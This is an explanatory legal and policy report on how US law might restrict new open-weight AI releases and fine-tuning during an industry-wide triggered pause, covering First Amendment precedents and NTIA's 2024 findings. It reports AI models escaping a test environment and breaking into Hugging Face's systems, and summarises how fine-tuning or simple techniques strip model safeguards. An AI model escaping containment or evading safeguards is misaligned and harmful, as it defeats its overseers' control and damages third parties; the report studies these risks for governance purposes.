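# Legal options for restricting new open-weight AI releases and fine-tuning during a triggered pause

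## What a triggered pause would have to stop

A triggered pause is a halt on specified AI development or release that binds all covered developers once a defined finding or event occurs. For example, if one company's tests showed that its newest model could break into well-defended computer networks unaided, every company under the rule would have to stop training or releasing comparable systems. Open-weight models complicate any such plan because anyone can download, run and modify their trained numerical parameters, even if the developer keeps everything else private. A company can switch off a model that runs only on its own servers, but it cannot switch off copies on other people's machines.

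### Weights and the people who handle them

A model's weights are the numbers that determine its behaviour, and producing them accounts for most of the cost of building it. In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) prefer "open-weight" to "open source" because many developers publish the weights but withhold the training data or the full code. Outsiders then cannot rebuild the model from scratch, but they can still run and alter it, which is what matters for a pause.

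The usual way to alter a model is fine-tuning, which is further training that typically takes a tiny fraction of the computation used to build the model. A hospital might fine-tune a model on medical records, or a university might adapt one to a language that large companies neglect. The same technique can train a model to stop refusing harmful requests.

Laws often measure the scale of training in FLOP. One FLOP is a single arithmetic operation, and the legal figure is the total number spent in training. A common rule of thumb is:

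training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Tokens are the word fragments that a model reads. The six comes from roughly two operations per parameter to process each token and about four more to work out how to adjust the weights afterwards. For models that use only some of their parameters on each token, only those active parameters count. By this formula, training a model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes 9 × 10^24 FLOP. Fine-tuning it later on 100 million tokens takes 6 × 10^19, or one part in 150,000. A legal threshold high enough to exempt ordinary developers will therefore miss nearly every fine-tuner, unless the computation used to train the original model also counts toward the threshold.

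Several parties are involved in producing, distributing and using an open-weight model. The original developer trains the model and publishes the weights. A hosting site stores them for download. The main one is Hugging Face, which held more than 200,000 text-generation models in July 2025, according to Özcan and colleagues. A cloud provider rents out the machines that large models need. A fine-tuner, meaning a person or company other than the original developer, trains the model further and may post the new version. Users run the original or a modified version, sometimes without knowing its history. One organisation can fill several of these roles, and the parties are often in different countries. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) notes that many rounds of modification and redistribution make it harder to say who is accountable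 for a harm.

### How one finding would stop everyone

The idea of a triggered pause goes back at least to 2023, when *Coordinated pausing*, by Alaga and Schuett of the Centre for the Governance of AI, proposed a five-step scheme. Developers test their frontier models for dangerous capabilities. When a model fails, its developer pauses. Other developers learn of the failure and pause work on similar models. The capability is then analysed and precautions are put in place. Work resumes only when the developers meet set safety thresholds.

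Alaga and Schuett described four ways to run this: a purely voluntary pause under public pressure, a pact among developers, a shared auditor, or a legal duty. The pact has an obvious antitrust problem, since competitors would be agreeing to hold back products. Alaga and Schuett also left open how dangerous a result must be to set off the pause and which other models count as "similar", so a lawmaker would have to settle both.

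Under the scheme, a pausing developer stops training (including fine-tuning), stops deployment, restricts access to similar models it has already deployed, and publishes no related research. Alaga and Schuett conceded that nobody can restrict access to a model already released openly, and they advised participants not to publish frontier weights. Not all developers have followed that advice. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) lists four Chinese models, GLM 5.3, Kimi K3, DeepSeek V4.1-Flash and Qwen3.8, among the capable open-weight models of September 2026.

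The proposal stayed fairly academic until the summer of 2026. On 28 July, employees of the leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a short statement warning that if AI systems automate AI research, capabilities might outrun anyone's ability to understand or control the results. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for pacing that research. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, named Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, among the signatories. The number of signatories later passed 1,300 (Fortune, 2026).

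The signatories wanted the option to slow down but did not ask any company to use it yet. They argued for involving governments because of competitive pressure. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* explains that all the companies may be safer if they all slow down, but a company that slows down alone falls behind. The statement does not mention published weights.

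In an accident a few weeks earlier, OpenAI's models got out of a closed test environment during a cybersecurity evaluation and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Fortune reported that OpenAI and Anthropic each took steps to pause training while they investigated such incidents, though both were reportedly also working on more powerful models. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest laboratories endorsed slower development on 12 September.

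### No law in force does this yet

Companies made these decisions about their own work. No US or EU law in force requires all other developers to act on one developer's finding.

The nearest American candidates are three state laws on frontier models. California and New York enacted theirs in 2025. Illinois followed on 6 July 2026 with an act that takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* lists the laws' common provisions as transparency reports, safety frameworks, incident reporting and whistleblower protection, with yearly independent audits added in Illinois.

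California's law gives a large developer 15 days from discovery to report a critical safety incident, and less if someone faces an imminent risk of death or injury (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2025). State officials may pass the report to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or appropriate state agencies. They are not authorized to share it with rival developers, who can't get it through the state's public records law either. So the government could lawfully withhold a finding that should stop the whole industry, and other developers could continue their work without knowing about it.

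Because they expected the technology to move faster than government, the lawmakers behind the three statutes called on the laboratories in September 2026 to negotiate a pacing framework among themselves, open to independent verification (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, 2026, *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws*). They seem to recognize that their own laws cannot order a pause, since they would otherwise have had less reason to ask.

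*Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) concludes that no federal agency has authority to license AI models and that Congress would have to grant it. The Institute for Law & AI's *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models* (2024) similarly judged that existing powers could only partly support oversight in general. Both analyses predate the summer of 2026, when the Trump administration showed that it could do a good deal with existing powers. Nolan reported that Anthropic suspended two models for several weeks to comply with export controls, though this was action against only one company's products. The EU AI Act likewise lets the European Commission act against the provider of a particular model, but has no mechanism for halting the rest of the industry at the same time. Bills before Congress in December 2026 would create a pause power, but none is law.

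### Stopping a release and stopping a fine-tuner

Suppose the power existed. It would have two quite different jobs to do.

A new release is a single decision by an identifiable company, so an order can name that company, and anyone can check whether it has obeyed by looking for the weights online. The order has to arrive before publication, because a release cannot be undone. Casper and colleagues contrast two OpenAI models. In April 2025 OpenAI found that an update to its closed model GPT-4o had made it excessively flattering and prone to encouraging self-harm, and restored the previous version. It could not have done that with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people were downloading from Hugging Face more than 3 million times a month. A release can also be beyond the reach of an order because the company is in another country.

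Many people who already hold the weights decide for themselves whether to fine-tune them. They need no further permission from the developer, who generally cannot see what they do. To stop them, a government would first have to find them or work through intermediaries whose services they need, such as hosting sites or cloud providers.

It is not obvious how many fine-tuners would matter. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) was published in November 2026 by Concordia AI, a Beijing-based safety organisation, and Z.AI, the company behind the GLM models. It points out that running and fine-tuning the largest open-weight models takes substantial computing power and expertise, so at the frontier the risk of misuse lies mostly with well-resourced actors. That helps a regulator, since people who need that much computing power often rent it. But the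 framework also notes that one maliciously modified copy can spread to a large number of users. A rule that stopped 90% of these fine-tuners would therefore achieve rather little if any of the others posted a modified model online.

### How far behind the published models are

Whether a pause needs to cover open-weight models depends largely on how far they trail the frontier. If they trailed by many years, a pause that covered only closed laboratories would stay effective for a long time. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, put the gap at four to seven months for cyber capabilities. It had measured a gap of six to ten months in its internal tests of open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

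AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports two kinds of test on two open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. The first was a set of 70 narrow tasks in areas such as reverse engineering and cryptography, ranging in difficulty from work for a technically minded novice to work for an expert with ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts at each task. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, performed about as well as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, released five months before it.

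AISI's second kind of test used simulated networks in which a model must carry out a whole attack by itself. One of them, "The Last Ones", has 32 steps across about 20 machines, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which was just under seven months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out seven months earlier and was behind the cyber frontier.

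AISI treats the network results as weaker evidence because it has fewer networks than tasks, and the networks lacked the active defenders and alarms that a well-protected company would have. It made no special effort to get the best performance from the open-weight models, so the true gap may be a little smaller. However, the closed models that GLM-5.2 matched came before the large jump in cyber ability that AISI saw in April 2026 with Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and AISI does not claim that open-weight developers will repeat that jump on the same schedule. The figures do not cover biology or any other field outside cyber.

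Even so, these estimates give a rough timeline. If a closed laboratory promptly reported a dangerous cyber capability, open-weight models already released would probably not have it yet. If the pause let open-weight developers keep releasing models, comparable capability might be available for download after only four to seven months. Stopping new releases is therefore more urgent than restricting existing models, at least at first. Existing models matter more if fine-tuners can add much of the missing capability themselves.

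### How well safeguards hold

Developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests, and closed developers add filters and monitoring around the model. Anyone running published weights on their own machine can leave out those added protections, so only the training remains. Fine-tuning can undo that too. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) cites AISI's finding that it can strip a model's safeguards in minutes. In *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel report that Hugging Face already hosts thousands of versions with the safeguards deliberately removed, including hundreds made from gpt-oss, whose release OpenAI had delayed for extra safety testing. Fine-tuning can also weaken safeguards by accident, and Tse and colleagues cite research in which ordinary, harmless data had this effect.

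*The Open-Weight Paradox* then argues that this is a poor reason to single out open weights, because researchers have used the same attack on closed models whose developers sell fine-tuning as a service. That is a fair point about safeguards in general, although the *International AI Safety Report 2026* judges them much easier to remove when the weights are open. The argument is weaker for a pause, because a company that sells fine-tuning can stop selling it the same day.

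Some work on sturdier safeguards is promising. Casper and colleagues report that removing whole fields of hazardous science from the training data can make a model harder to retrain for harm, but results have been mixed. They think that enough fine-tuning can undo any safeguard and that the realistic aim is to make harmful retraining burdensome.

### What openness is good for

A pause on open weights would also mean losing some benefits. Outside researchers can examine an open-weight model directly, and some safety research requires the weights. Organisations with confidential data can run the model on their own premises. Developers who cannot afford to train a frontier model can build on someone else's, and control over the technology spreads beyond a few rich companies. Tse and colleagues describe these benefits at length. Open-weight models can also be cheaper to run. AISI estimated that,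 at advertised rates, one full run on its simulated networks costs about $85 with Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. Attackers would benefit from the lower prices too.

The best recent example comes from the same break-in that helped set off the talk of a pause. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how the company tried to analyse a log of more than 17,000 events left by the intruding agents. It first tried leading closed models, but their safeguards blocked the work because the log was full of real attack commands and the providers' systems could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2 on its own machines and finished in hours what it says would usually take days, and none of the attacker's data or the stolen credentials left its premises.

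Hugging Face added that this is not an argument against safeguards on hosted models. The intruders were models from a closed laboratory, and the defenders relied on weights that a Chinese company had already published. A ban on new releases would still have let the defenders use those weights, but an order requiring hosting sites to take down existing models could have prevented the next victim from getting them, unless that victim had already saved a copy.

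## US court rulings on publishing code and technical secrets, from 1979

The First Amendment bars federal and state governments from abridging the freedom of speech, so any US government order against publishing weights has to satisfy it. The amendment does not bind private companies, so a laboratory or hosting site that voluntarily withholds weights raises no First Amendment question. Courts have not settled whether weights are speech. The nearest precedents concern a magazine article about the hydrogen bomb, encryption programs, software for unlocking DVDs and files for 3D-printing guns.

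### How judges test a restriction on speech

A judge first decides whether the First Amendment covers the activity. If it does not, the law needs only a rational connection to a legitimate purpose, which nearly every law has. If it does, the test depends mostly on what the government is targeting.

Strict scrutiny applies when a law singles out speech for its subject or message. The government must then show a compelling interest and prove that nothing less restrictive would serve it, and few laws pass. Intermediate scrutiny applies when a law aims at something other than the message and burdens speech only as a side effect. The usual test comes from *United States v. O'Brien* (1968), in which the Supreme Court upheld a man's conviction for burning his draft card in protest. Under that test, the government needs a substantial interest unrelated to suppressing expression, and it may not burden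 much more speech than that interest requires.

A prior restraint is a government order or licence requirement that stops speech before publication. Courts are especially suspicious of prior restraints because the public never sees what the government suppressed. In the Pentagon Papers case of 1971, the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from printing a secret history of the Vietnam War. Justice Potter Stewart, joined by one other justice, would have allowed an injunction only if disclosure would "surely result in direct, immediate, and irreparable damage" to the country.

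Licensing schemes also have to meet the procedural rules of *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a case about film censorship. The Supreme Court held that a censor must either grant the licence or go to court within a short, fixed time. The censor carries the burden of proof, and the court must decide promptly. In *Thomas v. Chicago Park District* (2002), the Court exempted permits that don't depend on content, such as those for large gatherings in parks, from the *Freedman* rules. Officials still need clear standards for these permits, and applicants must be able to challenge a refusal in court.

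### The hydrogen bomb article

In 1979 *The Progressive*, a small political magazine in Wisconsin, planned to print an article by the freelance writer Howard Morland on how a hydrogen bomb works. Morland had pieced the design together from public sources and interviews. The government sued under the Atomic Energy Act, which treats nuclear weapons design as secret even when a private citizen works it out alone. In March Judge Robert Warren forbade publication. He doubted that the article would let anyone build a bomb at home, but thought it might help a medium-sized country build one sooner. He accepted that a mistaken injunction would seriously infringe First Amendment rights, but thought that mistakenly refusing one might lead to nuclear war.

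*United States v. Progressive* is a rare case of a US court stopping the publication of technical information on security grounds, but it carries little authority because no higher court ruled on Judge Warren's reasoning. In September 1979, before the appeals court had ruled, a Madison newspaper printed a letter by Charles Hansen, a computer programmer, that contained much of the same information as the magazine's article. The government dropped the case, and the magazine ran the article in its November issue.

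A government defending an order against releasing weights could still use the judge's comparison of the two possible mistakes, because a release, unlike a delay, is permanent. The way the case ended is a weaker parallel, because Hansen could work out the principle of the bomb for himself, but nobody can work out a model's weights by reading about it. An outsider would have to steal them or pay to train a comparable model.

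### Encryption and DVD code

The idea that code is speech rests mainly on three appeals court rulings from 1999 to 2001. Most federal appeals courts, known as circuits, cover a region, and their rulings bind only the lower courts there. In *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey* (2026), a case about 3D-printable guns, the Third Circuit examined the three rulings closely and found that they differ considerably on which code is speech and why.

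*Bernstein v. Department of Justice* concerned export rules that required Daniel Bernstein, an academic, to get a licence before publishing the source code of an encryption program. Source code is the text that programmers write and read, which other software must translate into object code before a computer can run it. In 1999 the Ninth Circuit ruled for Bernstein, two to one. The majority treated source code as expression because cryptographers used it to state their ideas precisely and check one another's work, but it gave no opinion on object code.

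The majority then struck down the licence requirement as a prior restraint that lacked *Freedman*'s safeguards. Officials had 90 days to decide on an application or refer it to the President, but the President had no deadline, and applicants who were refused could not get meaningful review in court. The dissenting judge thought that encryption source code was a tool for building something, even if academics sometimes showed it to each other. The Ninth Circuit later withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, so *Bernstein* binds no court, though lawyers still cite it. The rehearing never took place because the government had relaxed the rules.

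Peter Junger, a law professor, challenged the same rules because he wanted to post encryption code on his website to show how computers work. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit ruled that the First Amendment protects source code in general. The court reasoned that programmers use code to exchange ideas, just as musicians use scores that most people cannot read. A judge would consider what the code does when it runs only when weighing the government's reasons under intermediate scrutiny. The court sent the case back without deciding whether the rules survived that test. *Junger* still binds courts in Ohio, Michigan, Kentucky and Tennessee.

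*Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001) shows that a publisher may gain little from having code count as speech. Eric Corley ran a hacker magazine whose website posted DeCSS, a program that unlocks encrypted DVDs, as both source and object code. Film studios sued under a copyright law that bans trafficking in such tools. The Second Circuit accepted that both kinds of code can be speech when one programmer shares them with another. But it applied intermediate scrutiny and upheld the ban, because the law was aimed at the program's ability to decrypt. The court left in place an injunction that barred Corley from posting DeCSS or knowingly linking to it.

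That ruling still stands, and it is probably the most useful precedent for a government that wants to restrict weights. The government could concede that weights carry information and still win by showing that its order targets what the weights do.

### The printable-gun cases

Defense Distributed, a Texas company, began posting files for printable gun parts in 2012 and added a complete plastic pistol, the Liberator, in May 2013. The State Department told it to take the files down, saying that posting them where foreigners could download them might be an unlicensed arms export. The company sued and asked for a preliminary injunction, a court order that would have let it publish while the case went on. The trial court refused, and in 2016 the Fifth Circuit upheld the refusal, reasoning largely that the harm to national security from publication would be permanent, while the company's loss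 would be temporary if it won in the end. The Fifth Circuit did not decide whether the files were speech.

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, objected that the lower court had weighed those interests wrongly, and that a preliminary injunction is the usual way to allow speech to continue until a court rules on the merits. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case, *Defense Distributed v. Dep't of State* (2018), in January 2018, and the government settled later that year. By then the restriction had lasted about five years without a final ruling on whether it was constitutional. *Is Code Protected Speech?* (2026) criticises the Fifth Circuit majority for not addressing the licensing scheme's lack of safeguards.

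In July 2018 New Jersey's attorney general threatened Defense Distributed with legal action, and in November the legislature made it a crime to give unlicensed people in the state digital files that may be used to program a 3D printer to make a gun. The company sued again, along with a gun-rights group whose members wanted the files. On 12 February 2026 the Third Circuit ruled against them.

The court agreed that the First Amendment can cover code but would not assume that it does. Whoever invokes the amendment must show that the particular use of the code communicates ideas. Judges are to consider:

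- the technical nature of the code, for example whether it is source or object code
- how people use it in context
- who is communicating through it, and to whom
- whether its purpose is to perform a function, express an idea or both
- what it communicates, if anything

The First Amendment does not cover purely functional code with no expressive purpose, use or intent. The court rejected *Junger*'s comparison of code with music because a score has no purely functional use. It instead compared code with navigational charts, which convey information but have been treated by courts as products, like a compass. Defense Distributed lost because its complaint listed file formats without explaining what the files did or expressed, and because it had turned down a chance to add those facts.

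The ruling is narrower than the result suggests because, as Defense Distributed's *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (2026) points out, the Third Circuit did not decide what level of scrutiny applied or address prior restraint. Bloomberg Law's *Ghost Gun Coding-as-Speech Loss Holds Line on Tech Regulation* (2026) describes the decision as improving technology companies' chances of First Amendment protection, since the court accepted that code can qualify. But two weeks later, a federal court in Florida adopted the five-factor test and refused temporary relief to another publisher for lack of facts.

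The petition asks the justices to resolve the conflict with *Junger*. According to the docket in the Supreme Court's *Defense Distributed v. Davenport* (2026), New Jersey at first declined to respond, the Court asked for a response in September, and the state filed its opposition on 25 November. The docket lists no decision yet. The petition also raises a dispute between the Texas and New Jersey courts over where the case belongs, so the justices could take the case without deciding the question about code.

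### Whether weights are speech

These rulings are hard to apply to model weights because nobody writes them. A developer writes the training code and chooses the data, and then an automatic process adjusts billions of numbers until the model performs well.

*There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights* (Rozenshtein, 2024) uses that difference to argue against First Amendment coverage. People use source code to express ideas to each other, whereas weights work mainly as instructions for machines. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* makes a similar distinction and predicts that the First Amendment will protect a model's algorithms but not its weights. On this view, an order against posting weights resembles a product safety rule, and developers could still publish papers explaining how they built the model.

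Model weights could still count as speech even though humans cannot read them. Nobody reads the numbers in a music file either, and a ban on sharing songs would plainly restrict speech. An essay on Lawfare, a legal analysis site, argues that language models deserve similar treatment because they are models of expressive activity, made out of speech, and concludes that strict scrutiny should apply.

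The comparison with music is imperfect, however, because a song file reproduces something a person composed. The legal scholar Peter Salib argues that a chatbot's answers express neither its maker's thoughts nor its user's, so they have no protected speaker. He would still give AI some protection as a tool that helps people speak and listen, but courts would review restrictions on it less strictly. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* argues similarly about outputs and accepts that weights have some First Amendment dimension.

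Barthold (2026), in *Why the First Amendment Protects Artificial Intelligence*, replies with two doctrines that apply even if the machine is not a speaker. The first is editorial control. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court treated a platform's choices about which posts to show as expressive, and Barthold says the same of a company's choices about training data, alignment objectives and guardrails. The second is the right to receive information, whatever its source. This right matters for foreign models because the Court relied on it in 1965 to strike down a law that made Americans ask the post office to deliver communist mail from abroad.

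Both points are stronger against rules about what a chatbot may say than against a halt on releasing weights. Under such a halt, a company could still train the model as it liked and offer it through its own servers. The public would therefore still have access to most of the outputs, but could not alter the model, run it privately or examine its internals.

Under existing precedent, the strongest argument for First Amendment coverage of weights is that people can learn from examining them. Researchers learn things from weights that they cannot learn from a chat window, and *Corley* extended coverage even to object code when programmers could get information from it. Under the Third Circuit's test, a university that posts weights so that others can check a published result would have a decent claim, while a company that posts nearly identical files mainly for customers to run would have a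 weaker one. An industry-wide rule is hard to base on a test that depends on the publisher's purpose. A judge might well prefer to assume that weights are covered and go straight to intermediate scrutiny, much as the Supreme Court did with a different national security law in *TikTok v. Garland* (2025).

### Licensing that could survive either answer

If it remains unsettled whether model weights are speech, Congress will have to legislate without knowing. Thorlin (2026), in *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet*, thinks a series of the Court's rulings has left the federal government only a narrow path to regulating open-weight AI. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, argues that any regime that licenses weights should include First Amendment protections, even though it is unclear whether weights are speech.

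This seems right for a pause in particular. If courts later decided that weights were not speech, the safeguards would have slowed the government a little and taken some lawyers' time. Without safeguards, a court that decided weights were speech could strike down the whole scheme during an emergency, as the Ninth Circuit did with the encryption rules in calmer circumstances.

*Freedman* indicates what protections a licensing law would need. The law would define which weights need a licence by measurable capabilities, and officials could not refuse one because they disliked the company or its model's opinions. If officials did not act by a fixed deadline, the developer could publish. To block a release for longer, the government would have to go to court and prove that the release was dangerous. Some of the evidence would be secret, but courts can handle that, as Judge Warren did in the *Progressive*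 case by reading classified statements in private.

The deadline would be the hardest part to set, because testing a frontier model properly may take weeks and *Freedman* allows restraint without a judge's approval only briefly. As a rough guide, the Supreme Court in *United States v. Thirty-Seven Photographs* (1971) read a customs law as giving officials 14 days to go to court after seizing imported pictures as obscene, and the trial court 60 days after that to decide.

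### A 90-day emergency order

Suppose Congress has clearly authorised emergency orders, so that neither a gap in agency powers nor the published exclusion (which keeps most already public software outside US export rules) blocks them. Lab A reports that its new model can break into well-defended networks unaided. The next day, the Commerce Department issues a 90-day order barring Lab B, another US company, from posting a new model's weights. Lab B asks a federal court to suspend the order.

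If the First Amendment does not cover weights, Lab B will almost certainly lose on this point. Preventing break-ins is a legitimate purpose, and keeping a possibly dangerous model offline for three months is a rational way to pursue it. Lab B could still argue that the department exceeded its powers or ignored the required procedure.

Under intermediate scrutiny, the order would probably survive if the government had gathered solid evidence for it. The government's interest is substantial and unrelated to ideas. Lab B may still publish its research, sell access to the model and let outside researchers study the weights under supervision. The three-month length is also defensible. AISI estimates that open-weight models lag by four to seven months, so the delay could give defenders time before anyone else published something comparable. The order would be much harder to defend if a foreign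 company had already posted an equally capable model, because the court would ask what the delay achieved.

Under strict scrutiny, the outcome would be doubtful. Lab B would propose less restrictive measures, such as extra safeguards or a staged release. The government could answer that fine-tuning strips safeguards within minutes and that the last stage of a staged release is as permanent as any other release. Its main difficulty would be that the finding concerned Lab A's model. To justify restricting Lab B, it would need evidence about Lab B's model, and a triggered pause is designed to take effect before anyone has collected that evidence for every company. A quick test of each affected model might provide enough evidence. An order covering every open-weight model, including small ones that clearly lack the capability, would almost certainly fail.

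If the court treats the order as a classic prior restraint, the government would probably lose on Justice Stewart's standard. It would have to show that releasing the weights would surely and immediately lead to disaster, but the harm depends on what unknown people choose to do with them. As written, the order also fails *Freedman*, because an agency imposed it for the full 90 days without going to court. On the customs timetable, a judge would have ruled by day 74. A better-drafted order would freeze the release for two weeks at most, and the government would use that time to seek an injunction for the rest of the 90 days. The government's best answer is that, under *Thomas*, *Freedman*'s strict timetable may not apply if the order is aimed at what the weights can do and not at any content.

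The 90 days would probably run out before an appeals court could rule, so the outcome would depend on whether a trial judge suspended the order at the start. The Fifth Circuit's reasoning about permanent harm would favour the government at that stage. Repeated renewals would weaken the government's position by making the delay look less temporary.

### Orders against fine-tuning

An order against fine-tuning would restrict what people do with weights on their own machines. Training a model privately does not by itself communicate anything to anyone, so the order looks more like a regulation of conduct, and the law of prior restraint would have little relevance until the fine-tuner tries to post the result. Posting it is publication, so the full analysis of Lab B would apply.

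A fine-tuner could still argue that fine-tuning is protected speech. In *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011), the Supreme Court remarked that creating and spreading information are both speech, although the Third Circuit held that the decision did not depend on that remark. Barthold's point about editorial choice may apply better to fine-tuners than to the original developers, since someone who picks a few thousand examples by hand makes more deliberate choices than a company that trains on much of the internet.

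Such an order would be hard to draft. A ban on all fine-tuning would stop the hospital adapting a model to its medical records, and a court could strike it down for restricting far more than the danger required. A ban on training with material about cyberattacks would be narrower, but it would restrict information by subject, which invites strict scrutiny. The government could instead forbid fine-tuning that raises a model's score on a hacking test above a set limit. This would resemble the New Jersey law, which the Third Circuit found clear enough because it covered only files that could program a printer to make a gun or its parts. But unlike someone sharing a gun file, who can usually tell what it prints, a fine-tuner may not know what a model can do until training ends.

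The Fourth Amendment, which protects people against unreasonable searches, would also limit enforcement. Investigators would generally need a warrant to search a fine-tuner's own computers, and they would need a reason to suspect that person to get one.

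## The NTIA report that chose monitoring over restriction, 2023 to 2024

Under all but the most lenient First Amendment test, a court would want evidence that publishing weights is dangerous. In 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), the Commerce Department agency that advises the president on telecommunications and internet policy, concluded that the evidence did not yet justify restrictions. It advised the government to keep monitoring the evidence and be ready to act if it changed.

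### An order to study open weights

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, on AI safety, in October 2023. Its provision on open weights required the Secretary of Commerce to consult the public on the risks and benefits of publishing powerful models' weights, and then to send the president a report with recommendations. The provision did not restrict publication. NTIA carried out the consultation, requesting comments in February 2024 and receiving 332. It published the report, *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), on 30 July.

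The order was concerned with "dual-use foundation models", which it defined as models with at least tens of billions of parameters, trained on broad data, that perform very well, or could easily be modified to perform very well, at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. Its examples were helping non-experts to make weapons of mass destruction, automating powerful cyberattacks and evading human control. The definition therefore covered a harmless model that a little fine-tuning would make dangerous. A model still met the definition if it had safeguards.

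NTIA was uneasy about the size requirement. Meta's Llama 3 8B, with 8 billion parameters, beat the older Llama 2 70B on several benchmarks, and some tools for designing biological molecules have only a few hundred million parameters. A restriction based on size would miss such models, and probably more of them each year.

### Marginal risk

Plenty of tools can do harm, so NTIA looked at marginal risk, which is the risk that open weights add beyond what closed models and existing tools already allow. Under NTIA's test, a risk counts as a reason to restrict a future release only if it is greater than:

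- the risk from a similar model whose weights stay private
- the risk from other technology, such as search engines, and from AI models outside the order's definition
- the risk from weights that people can already download

NTIA applied the same comparisons to benefits.

Suppose a developer plans to publish a model that can turn security fixes into attacks. Anyone who studies a published fix can try to work out the flaw and attack users who have not yet received the update. In 2024, NTIA could not tell whether open-weight models added much to the overall danger of cyberattacks. Attackers already had free hacking tools such as Metasploit and might not bother to learn new ones. NTIA thought the largest near-term effect might be on phishing and similar tricks.

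Better evidence now comes from *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Lee, 2026), in which the research group Epoch AI describes a test of Z.ai's open-weight model GLM-5.3. The model built working attacks on six versions of Firefox from fixes that had not yet reached users, for about $1,000 each. This goes beyond older tools such as Metasploit, which mostly supplies attacks that somebody has already written. Skilled people could already do this work, but many more people can afford $1,000 than have those skills.

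The comparison with closed models also suggests a real marginal risk. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests, while the same techniques failed against Anthropic's safeguarded Claude models. They work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, so some caution about their results is reasonable. Even without these results, the ease of removing safeguards from published weights would suggest a real marginal risk.

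The result of comparing a model with existing weights depends on when the model is released. GLM-5.3 added risk when it came out because earlier open-weight models were worse at building attacks. Once people have downloaded it, a second model of equal ability adds little risk, so the test would give the government little reason to block its release. Each release therefore makes the next one easier to defend. NTIA tried to prevent this conclusion by adding that the existence of unsafe systems does not make it wise to distribute another one.

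If fine-tuners could cheaply bring an older open-weight model up to the new model's level, blocking the new release would achieve little. A regulator would therefore need to test what existing weights can do both as published and after fine-tuning.

### Restrict, promote or monitor

NTIA considered restricting the weights of some classes of model by banning publication, requiring licences, controlling exports or making developers widen access in stages. Restrictions could keep some models, such as those trained on biological data, away from people who would adapt them for harm, and could slow rival countries that build on American releases. But they would hamper outside researchers, including safety researchers, and might drive talent and investment abroad. Developers in other countries could still publish their models. A badly drawn rule would also miss some harms, since people make sexual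 images of children with models far below the order's size limit. Some commenters also raised First Amendment concerns.

At the other extreme, the government could leave developers alone or support open models through subsidies and procurement rules. This would burden companies least and could help small firms and universities. But NTIA thought it would limit the government's ability to understand or prepare for new risks.

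NTIA chose to monitor open-weight models continuously and build the capacity to respond. That would give the government time to hire experts and let it aim later measures at specific risks. NTIA acknowledged that monitoring costs public money, burdens small companies and can expose trade secrets, and that a government that does it badly may spend the money without reducing the risk. It also admitted that the government could not yet monitor or respond to many of the risks.

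The report's central finding was that there was "not sufficient evidence on the marginal risks" to justify restrictions at that time, or to rule them out for the future. One of its reasons for not recommending restrictions was that a ban would prevent researchers from gathering the evidence needed to judge a ban. That is reasonable for models with modest abilities, but much less so for a model that might be very dangerous, because a release is permanent. NTIA recognised this problem and warned that, unless research improved, evidence of a risk might arise only after developers had built or released the models that posed it.

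### Collecting evidence, evaluating it and acting

NTIA wanted the government to standardise how developers and auditors test models, and to compel audits of some closed models where it had the authority. Closed models are usually ahead of open-weight models, so their abilities give early warning of what open-weight models will be able to do. The government would also set criteria for which models need testing before their weights are released. For each risk, it would specify in advance the indicators to watch, a threshold for each and possible responses.

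They would then compare the indicators with the thresholds. They would also measure what NTIA called the "policymaking runway", the time between a capability's first appearance in a leading closed model and its appearance in an open-weight one. A restriction works best during that period. NTIA advised against relying on a single number such as training FLOP and listed ten factors to consider, including the training data, the number of users and the model's measured performance on particular tasks.

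The government would consider acting once the marginal risks "substantially outweigh" the marginal benefits. The restrictions on access that NTIA listed were:

- a ban on all public access, including access through the developer's own service
- a ban on publishing the weights, with public access to a hosted version
- structured access, in which the government sets guidelines for who may use which capabilities
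- a licence requirement before release
- an order to hosting sites to keep restricted weights off their platforms or limit who can get them

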